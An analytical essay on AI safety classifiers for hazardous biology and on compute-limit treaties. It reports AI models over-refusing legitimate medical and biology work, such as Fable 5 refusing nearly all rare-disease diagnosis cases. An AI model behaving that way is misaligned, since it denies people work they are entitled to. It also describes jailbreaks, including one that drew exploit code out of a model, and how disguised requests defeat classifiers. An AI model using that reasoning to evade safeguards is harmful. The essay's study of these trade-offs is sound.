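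A separate set of 15 prompts comes closer to real danger. They are open requests for practical help in making something more harmful, with no mention of a medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models, including Grok, GPT-5.5, Kimi and all four Claude models, refused at least 95 percent of the time. Three models, including Llama, refused once in 75 attempts. If this set replaces the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini recognized open requests for harm but tended to help with dual-use research, often only in part and with warnings. Whether that makes it a poor or a precise judge depends on how much dual-use research a society wants to allow. The 15 prompts are also easy cases, since a team with something to hide would not write so openly.

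Whether Anthropic's models refused a request depended partly on the method. For benign human proteins, they refused 10 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline organisms, they refused 35 percent of requests to write analysis software and 100 percent of other requests. These patterns suggest a policy that treats hands-on design as riskier than analysis. That is a reasonable use of context, but the policy would still make work hard for someone designing enzymes for medicine.

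### Stricter on danger, unchanged on ordinary biology

Marshall and colleagues tested whether a model can refuse more dangerous requests without also refusing more harmless ones. They gave 52 models 542 prompts, all written by specialists with doctorates and sorted into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The second has 149 on dual-use methods that verified scientists should be able to ask about. The third has 144 on biology that everyone should be able to ask about, including harmless questions on alarming subjects. A model does well if it refuses the first two sets and answers the third.

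Correct refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differed much less on the harmless set, where most answered more than 98 percent of prompts. Anthropic's strict models were the exception, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3 percent, Opus 4.7 answering 78.7 percent, and the others between 86 and 89 percent. Their mistakes clustered in themes close to the boundary, such as general questions about risky subjects.

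Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best evidence that a system can become stricter without losing precision. In May it correctly refused 45.5 percent of the prompts in the first two sets. When Marshall and colleagues ran the same prompts again on 2 July, it refused 73.5 percent, and its results on the harmless set had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all of the July refusals came from a filter at the API, which had produced none of the refusals in May. So a filter that acts before the model can be fairly precise, even though the one in front of GPT-5.5 blocked much routine work.

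Either Google raised Gemini's trade-off curve or its old threshold was looser than it needed to be. A judge that starts out letting most things through can improve its detection at first with few extra refusals of harmless questions, but the last gains seem to require many more. Sonnet 4.6 refused only about one percentage point more of the dangerous prompts than Opus 4.7 and one and a half more than Opus 4.8, and none of these three matched Gemini's near-perfect record on harmless questions.

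The harmless prompts may also be too easy to recognize. They are generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a judge could separate the two sets partly by style. The benchmark is also scored for a general user, so refusing a dual-use question counts as correct even though a working virologist might have asked it. A judge can be precise for the public and still have a high false-positive rate for specialists, which helps explain why Opus 4.7 could answer most of the harmless questions here yet refuse three quarters of the benign protein-design tasks in RefusalBench.

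Two other models moved in the opposite direction between May and July. GPT-5.5's correct refusals fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Opus 4.8's did not change. Developers can change a judge without changing the model's name, so a measured error rate may be out of date within weeks. A civilization that relied on AI judges for centuries would have to keep testing them.

Even the models with the best scores have gaps. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40 percent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Adding a second judge from another company would help little there, because the judges share this gap.

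### Refusals in ordinary medicine

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much Fable 5 knows about medicine. It uses eight existing tests, four with text alone and four with images, and records refusals separately from wrong answers. The questions come from medical exams, research abstracts, scans and patient records. None was written to conceal a weapons project, so the refusals are a fairly direct count of false positives, but the study doesn't measure how often Fable 5 detects a concealed project.

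Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions (17.4 percent) from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 20 percent of questions about published abstracts. On RareBench, where the model must suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. On four text tests, including these three, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused between 0 and 0.4 percent. Fable 5 had enough medical knowledge to answer well. It was right on 96.6 percent of the MedQA questions it did answer, about as often as GPT-5 was on the whole test.

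The judge was more likely to refuse questions from the basic science part of the MedQA exam, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology. These made up 92 percent of the questions it refused, compared with 45 percent of those it answered. The pattern was similar on a test with clinical images. The judge seems to have reacted to explanations of how the body works, which every medical student has to learn, though a weapons designer might also need them.

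RareBench does not fit this explanation. Its prompt began by describing the model as a clinical decision support system, so Okonkwo and colleagues sent the 1,115 refused cases again with a plain request for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. In this second run, it refused 99.7 percent of the cases from the RAMEDIS collection but only 48.8 percent of those from HMS, a smaller collection. (Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these percentages to the first run, but the counts behind them add up to the 1,011 refusals of the second.) The refused RAMEDIS cases were mostly severe metabolic disorders of childhood, so the type of disease seems to matter, though not consistently. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refused the third. With one attempt per case, chance could explain that difference.

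Okonkwo and colleagues also expected the refused questions to go to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's release documents described, but found no sign of this in 1,945 refusals. This is probably because they used the API, where customers had to switch the fallback on. A false positive does more harm without the fallback, because the doctor receives no answer instead of Opus 4.8's, which put the right disease first in 27 percent of cases on RareBench.

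These figures describe Fable 5 as it was in July 2026. Anthropic had launched it with almost all biology blocked, as a precaution against misuse, and retrained the classifier in August. Anthropic reports that the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85 percent, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. The RareBench result therefore does not measure the present error rate, but it does show that an AI judge described as examining each request can in practice block most of a field, including the diagnosis of sick children.

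### Reading the design instead of the description

Removing the free text from a plan is one way to make a judge less dependent on wording. BioFirewall, the software that Ali and colleagues built, checks plans for editing human genomes before anyone orders the DNA. It discards the free text, including the stated purpose, and uses only fixed fields that record what the plan would insert, where, by what kind of edit, on what scale, and whether children could inherit the change. It then allows the plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. This prevents a persuasive story from affecting the result. A false entry in one of the fields still might, and the defences Ali and colleagues describe don't cover the step that fills in the fields.

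BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. From this Ali and colleagues calculate that its false-refusal rate is at most 1.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent plans is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 288 this gives an upper bound of 1.03 percent. But the plans were not independent, because 280 of them used one template, which switches off a single gene, and differed only in the gene's name. The other eight came from two more templates. If each template counts as one independent case, *n* is 3 and the upper bound rises to 63.2 percent. Ali and colleagues report both figures and claim no guarantee for real use. The count also leaves out any legitimate plan that the software flagged for review, which would still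 delay the researcher. The result is encouraging for one very common kind of experiment but provides almost no evidence about unusual ones, where a judge is most likely to err.

The same study tested whether general-purpose models can recognize a hazard from the protein sequence itself. It gave three Claude models 844 sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and the rest were harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 stand-ins, often describing them as proteins that defend against microbes. Many did share the shape of such proteins, so the description was sensible, but the conclusion about safety was wrong. Opus 4.8 mostly declined to classify the stand-ins. If its refusals count as warnings, it caught 83 percent of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the harmless sequences. A small specialized classifier caught 98.8 percent at the same false-positive rate, but BioFirewall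 does not yet include it. Opus's refusals must have depended on the sequences, because the rest of the request never changed, but a model that can't identify what a protein does is a weak basis for deciding whether a laboratory may make it.

When a request's wording and its biology suggest different levels of danger, most current AI judges go by the wording. Besides their 61 routine tasks, Wintermute and colleagues wrote 46 that hide a hazard in the attached data and avoid obvious warning terms. They ran both sets on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate work more often than the dangerous work, so Youden's J would be negative for most of them on this test.

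The two refusal rates were also strongly correlated across the combinations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this to mean that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone would also fit a simpler explanation, that some companies are stricter about everything. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is stronger evidence for the effect of wording, because words like "pathogen" appear much more often in those tasks than in the hidden hazards. However, some of the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and a cautious developer might refuse them on purpose.

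More reasoning might help a judge look past the wording. In a second version of the test, the agents had to decide whether to accept each task and give a reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hidden hazards, up from 13 percent when they had only received the task. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate, routine tasks also rose, from 4 to 20 percent, and the filter still blocked another 40 percent. These figures are preliminary because the filters left few runs in which the models could reason.

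In practice, "judged in context" has described two different kinds of system. Grok 4.20 in May and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July separated sensitive from ordinary biology well, using the target, the method and the detail of the request. Fable 5's first classifier and the filters in front of several other models mostly reacted to the topic. Systems that judge mostly by topic are about as imprecise as a cap on computing time, because they hold back nearly everyone who works near a sensitive subject. They are also easier to get around, since a team can change its vocabulary much more easily than it can work without computers.

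## Why a judge that must resist deception blocks more

When a weapons team describes its work as vaccine research, the work is no less dangerous, but the judge has weaker evidence of the danger. The judge's designers can respond by blocking more requests that look harmless or by building a judge that is harder to fool. Anthropic did some of each with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and in between it withdrew the model from all its customers for almost three weeks.

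### The safety margin

Suppose a judge scores each request from 0 to 100, and every dangerous request would score at least 70 if the team described it honestly. A threshold of 70 would catch them all. If clever wording can lower a score by up to 20 points, the designers must lower the threshold to 50 to catch the same requests, and the judge will also block every honest request that scores between 50 and 70. This band is the safety margin, and it must be as wide as the largest drop in score that a disguise can produce. A judge that people can easily fool therefore needs a wide margin, whereas a limit on chips needs no margin.

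Each extra point of margin usually blocks more honest requests than the one before. Most biology is harmless, so honest requests that score 55 will probably far outnumber those that score 65.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the margin with examples from computer security. Some requests are plainly harmful, such as one to build a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Others are ambiguous, such as one to search for flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. The classifier blocks both kinds, along with a margin of requests that are probably benign. This margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak only unblocks requests within the margin, so the user gets help that was probably harmless anyway. The margin doesn't protect against narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock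 one dangerous behaviour, or universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

Disguise also changes which requests a judge should allow under the blocking rule. Suppose a judge receives 20,000 requests a year that look like routine vaccine research, and one of them is dangerous. If the judge's threshold for blocking is a one in 10,000 chance of danger, it should allow these requests. Now suppose nine more weapons teams each send one request disguised the same way. About one request in 2,000 is then dangerous, so the judge should block them all, including 19,999 from honest researchers whose work has not changed.

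The judge has to block the new group of requests and also keep blocking the openly alarming ones. A larger share of the openly alarming requests now come from honest researchers, because the nine weapons teams have stopped sending them. But if the judge began to allow these requests, the teams would go back to sending them.

Harmful biology is easier to disguise because it overlaps with harmless biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A team with bad intentions can truthfully describe many of its steps in the same terms.

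### Moving the threshold or improving the judge

Making a judge more accurate raises its trade-off curve, while widening the margin only moves the judge along it. In the bell-curve model of the million-project example, the deceived judge had to block about 17.5 percent of legitimate projects to detect 95 percent of the dangerous ones, because disguise had brought the two groups' scores closer together. If a better judge recovers a third of the lost distance between the scores, it can detect 95 percent while blocking about 5 percent of legitimate projects, roughly as many as the input limit stops. If it recovers two thirds, it blocks about 1 percent, the same as before anyone used a disguise.

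More evidence can make a judge more accurate. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives two reasons: the records help the company detect attacks spread over many requests, and they help it find and reduce false positives. Customers give up some privacy for this accuracy. Anthropic has since announced a system that will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

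A judge also has to withstand repeated attempts to deceive it. If a disguised request has a 1 percent chance of getting through, and each attempt is independent, a team that tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that to 5 percent through strictness alone, the designers would have to cut the chance per attempt to about one in 5,900, which would probably require a very wide margin. They can instead make attempts expensive or easy to detect. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before the model has produced any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest researchers also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake, but the charge deters repeated attempts without making the classifier stricter.

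### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company no longer thought this was enough, partly because it was concerned about well-resourced groups and partly because the new models could do more real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists use this type of virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

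Anthropic therefore set Fable 5 to pass most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, knowing that most of the people affected would have legitimate reasons for asking. Anthropic later explained that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Biologists would have been using an older model during that delay anyway, so they lost little by the decision, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. But biologists still lost a great deal compared with having Fable 5 with an accurate classifier.

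The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but most sessions had nothing to do with biology. Okonkwo and colleagues later found that the model refused nearly every case on a rare-disease test. The rerouting also caused an immediate backlash among AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Before the release, outside testers paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. The US government then intervened over a much narrower technique that researchers at Amazon had found. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

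On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

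The suspension was far less selective than the classifier. The classifier had affected fewer than one session in twenty, and people who used Anthropic's own apps still got an answer from Opus 4.8. The suspension affected every session, including those of Americans who only wanted help with a spreadsheet, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. The government had distinguished between two groups of people, but a restraint can only separate groups that whoever applies it can tell apart, and nobody could tell in time which group a user belonged to.

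Anthropic argued that the suspension was a mistake. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, since nobody knows how to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

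Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its comparison with weaker models is a strong argument, and other researchers could repeat the comparison. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so its side is hard to assess. It could reasonably have taken a jailbreak found within three days as a sign that people would soon find worse ones. That would be a reason to investigate quickly, and perhaps to suspend the model during the investigation, even if this jailbreak was harmless. A civilization that relied on AI judges during a long reflection would face the same decision whenever it found a flaw in one. Without a more selective fallback, it would have to choose between trusting a doubtful judge and stopping everyone.

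### The return and the August revision

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more. For many programmers, the new classifier had much the same effect as moving the old one's threshold to leave a wider margin.

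The suspension also gave Anthropic a reason to err on the side of blocking. It had lost the use of its best model over a single jailbreak, while wrongly blocking a debugging request loses it only some goodwill. A judge's designers may therefore make it block more than the risk to the public justifies, because they face the consequences of a well-publicized miss while most of the harm from false positives falls on their users.

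Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would consider how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government that accepted such a scale could respond to a minor flaw with something less drastic than a suspension.

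Anthropic began to narrow the margin in biology. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. On 7 August, it announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85 percent in its own tests of the retrained classifier. The system still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

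A fall of 85 percent could mean that the judge had become more accurate, more lenient, or both. The judge in the bell-curve model detects 95 percent of dangerous projects and blocks 17.5 percent of legitimate ones. If its designers cut wrongful blocks by 85 percent by moving the threshold alone, its detection rate falls to about 74 percent, but if they do so by making it more accurate, it can still detect 95 percent. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the change. Anthropic published neither figure, reporting only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

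Much of the gain was probably real. The first classifier had blocked almost everything in biology, so the designers could exempt whole groups of questions of little use to a weapons team. A weapons team that disguised its request as a question about a blood test would mostly get an answer about blood tests. The gain is likely to be harder to repeat in virology, where an answer that helps a vaccine team may also help a weapons team.

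Anthropic also counts errors differently from the researchers it blocks. It defines a false positive as a block on content that its rules allow. Those rules restrict dual-use research, so when the classifier stops a genuine vaccine team from doing virology, Anthropic records a correct block, but the team considers it a false positive. Anthropic now describes biology as one of the areas where its false-positive rate is lowest, which can be true even if the classifier blocks nearly every professional virologist.

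*Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the model's successor, describes the 85 percent reduction more narrowly, as applying to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a new policy that allows the model to search for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The policy changed which projects count as dangerous, without making the judge more accurate or more lenient towards those that still do. The Amazon researchers had mostly obtained help with finding flaws, so much of what the June jailbreak achieved was permitted a few months later.

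A better fallback model can also reduce what wrongly blocked users lose, without changing the error rate. At launch, Fable 5 passed blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8. By August it passed them to the newer Opus 5, so wrongly blocked researchers probably lost less. This only works while the fallback model is too weak to help a weapons team much, which limits how capable it can become.

### Asking who the researcher is

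Better rules had made everyday questions easier to separate from dangerous ones, but professional biology questions were still hard to separate. Anthropic addressed this with tiered access, which gives verified users permissions that the general public does not have. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, announced with Fable 5.1, offers professionals Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with safeguards designed for life sciences research and development. The other safeguards, including those against helping with cyberattacks, stay in place.

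Verification can improve precision without making the judge better at telling a vaccine from a weapon, because it adds evidence that isn't in the request. In the example of the vaccine requests, one in 2,000 was dangerous, and the judge should have blocked any request with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. If dangerous requests are more than five times rarer among verified researchers, the judge can allow the same request from them that it must refuse from the public. If they are 100 times rarer, only one in 200,000 is dangerous, which leaves the judge a wide margin for error.

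The benefit of verifying professionals depends on how much rarer dangerous requests are among them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Someone may also steal a trusted user's identity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes attempts at misuse by attackers who had taken over business customers' credentials, and adds that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Verified accounts are also more valuable to steal because they have more permissions. A safe programme therefore still needs a judge that monitors what verified users do, but this judge can have a much narrower margin.

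A developer can give different users different levels of access. In computer security, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, so that a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. The models open to the general public still block most security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI likewise gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber abilities.

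Tiered access removes false positives mainly for people who can prove who they are, and verification takes time. At the launch in June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join within weeks. By 27 August, it had enrolled its first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use its Opus models. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only some US organizations could use it, though the company was working with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that vetted life scientists can now apply to use that newer model.

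Researchers without an institution are likely to find this hardest. Anthropic has said that both individuals and organizations can qualify, but its sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to notify people if "your organization may be eligible". A retired virologist or the founder of a new company may have the right knowledge and intentions but no employer to confirm them. Anthropic's discounted subscription for scientists, a separate scheme that does not lift the biology restrictions, for example, requires applicants to lead a research group, or hold an equivalent position, at an academic or nonprofit institution. This requirement is easy to check, but it excludes many honest people.

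These researchers may be missing a lot. An early step in developing many drugs is designing a protein that binds to a chosen target in the body. Anthropic had two outside organizations test designs by Mythos 5.1 for 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. At the typical rate, a researcher would have to test three to five times as many designs for each success. The disadvantage may be smaller than this, because these researchers can still use Opus 5, for which Anthropic gives no comparable figure.

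## How limits on computing power work, and what else they stop

An AI judge becomes more precise when it learns more about a request or the person making it. A limit on computing power restricts the machines that would do the work, whatever the request and whoever makes it. Two recent proposals describe in detail how this might be done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban large training runs. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its forecasts, published Plan A, which would let training grow slowly in inspected data centres. Both are meant to delay superintelligence for years or decades, much less than the centuries Ord has in mind for the long reflection.

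### Why governments can limit computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but compute comes from physical chips. Large collections of chips are visible. Suppliers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and only a few firms make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that advanced AI needs compute and will probably need more as its abilities widen.

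*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the MIRI draft, describes how narrow the supply chain is. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the company's wafer supply, not electricity, is the bottleneck. Governments that control these few firms can therefore decide who gets new chips.

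Limits applied at the factory can also be fairly selective, so governments could ration AI chips without rationing phones. Some production lines make chips for both, but inspectors can recognize AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

Inspectors can find chips more easily after the sale when many are in one place. The chips are usually counted in H100s, an Nvidia model that was among the most common in AI data centres in 2025. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The research group Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite images and public records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports the group's warning that many sites using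 less than 100 megawatts may escape notice and could together hold a lot of compute. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, that question remains unanswered.

A cap that applies only to huge sites is hard to evade. To enforce a cap on small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informers, and people can falsify sales records much as they can falsify the description of a project.

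### What a count of operations leaves out

Both proposals measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the pieces of text or other data it trains on. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The result is the same whether the tokens come from children's stories, medical records or the genomes of viruses.

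A limit on FLOP therefore distinguishes projects only by size, so it is precise only if dangerous projects are larger than legitimate ones. This is partly true of superintelligence, because the most capable models have so far needed the most training. It is not true of engineered viruses. Under a cap on training, the hypothetical weapons team could still use any existing model to design its virus. The MIRI draft isn't meant to prevent this, since its purpose is to prevent superintelligence.

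Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The cap therefore needs a safety margin for this uncertainty, though not for disguise. They set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none was a superintelligence. A ban that stopped them all would not have directly prevented a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would reply that every such model brings developers closer to a danger point that nobody can locate, so a ban has to start well before it. That is a reasonable argument for a wide margin, but the margin covers nearly every leading AI product of 2025.

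### The MIRI draft, line by line

The draft puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries would join. A technical body would run the inspections and could revise the numbers, subject to a veto by either power. The main limits would affect legitimate work as follows:

| Limit | Legitimate work it would catch | Legitimate work it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | A large new model for teaching or translation | Running models that already exist |
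| Ban on further training of a finished model above 10^23 FLOP | Extensive retraining of an open model for hospitals | Light retraining and better prompts |
| Approval and monitoring of training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A university's mid-sized model, especially if it uses a new method | Training below 10^22 FLOP |
| Monitored sites for more than 16 H100-equivalents | Every supercomputer, including those that simulate the climate | Home computers and small research clusters |
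| Restrictions on research | Cheaper training methods, better AI chips, new kinds of AI | Drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling |

The training limits work much like Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for doctors. Small runs are allowed, large ones are banned, and those in between need review. For these, the developer must hand over all the training code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. A hospital in India with a better way to train a diagnostic model would have to wait until the technical body had added the technique to the list and both countries had approved the run.

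The limit of 16 H100-equivalents makes illegal training slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that speed, the same chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break that limit in secret, so the agreement relies on an ordinary legal rule to prevent this and on a physical limit to slow larger training runs.

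Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit affects almost no hobbyists. It affects universities more. MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The same page estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On those figures, an animation studio that networked between 48 and 160 powerful PCs in one building would reach the limit without doing any AI work.

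Owners of monitored chips could usually keep using them. But if inspectors could not rule out forbidden training at a site, the owner would have to switch off the AI hardware there. A climate laboratory could lose the use of its supercomputer without breaking any rule.

The technical body could grant exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions would make the agreement more precise, but somebody would have to check, for example, whether a project really was medical.

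The research restrictions would intrude most on science. They cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues hope that the harm outside AI would be negligible, but concede that the restrictions might have to be broad within it. That hope may be too optimistic, because a ban on designing more efficient chips would also slow the drug researchers and climate scientists who would use them, and whom the agreement is meant to spare.

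In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. The world would forgo some beneficial AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a larger risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. By the blocking rule, a harm that large can justify many false positives. Someone who puts the probability at one in 100,000, or who thinks the treaty would barely reduce it, could apply the same rule and reject the treaty.

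### Plan A's inspected data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a story in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes how the deal begins. In 2029 both countries pause all new training, though people can still use existing models. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. Within a year, inspectors account for the chips of every company that owns more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. This threshold is 175 times the limit in the MIRI draft, so most university clusters would fall well below this threshold.

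The owners then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities that rises at the same rate in both countries, until AI matches the best human experts around 2035. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly sympathetic review, the plan lets compute production grow up to fourfold each year. A cap that loose would hold back far less legitimate work than a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and Plan A predicts very fast economic growth under it.

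The plan depends on finding nearly all the chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project estimates governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to many of the rest. Hamamoto points out a slightly different figure in the scenario's main text, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

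If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the world's compute, the total is about 280 million, and the missing 1.5 percent would be about 4.2 million. Scher and colleagues' 16 chips needed two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 4.2 million would need about four minutes. Hidden chips would be scattered and badly connected, but even at a thousandth of that speed they would need only about three days.

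A search that finds 98.5 percent of chips therefore could not enforce the MIRI draft's ban if one government held the rest. Plan A can tolerate the missing chips because it relies on a secret project being much slower than the legal ones. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. *Plan A by AI 2040* objects that this calculation depends on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute such a project would need.

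Consumer hardware is a smaller worry at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could do that in secret. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer hardware.

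Plan A calls for one of two responses if production of consumer devices is heading for about twice its current level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could cap production and let companies trade permits, which would make phones and laptops more expensive for everyone. Or manufacturers could redesign the chips so they cannot train AI, then sell as many as they like. The redesign would be much more precise, provided nobody found a way around it.

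Alexander expects the chip rules themselves to raise prices by perhaps a few percent. He compares them to US controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. A month's supply still costs only $14, but patients often miss prescriptions because of administrative errors and occasionally face severe shortages. The comparison shows that a restraint can cost little money and still hurt legitimate users.

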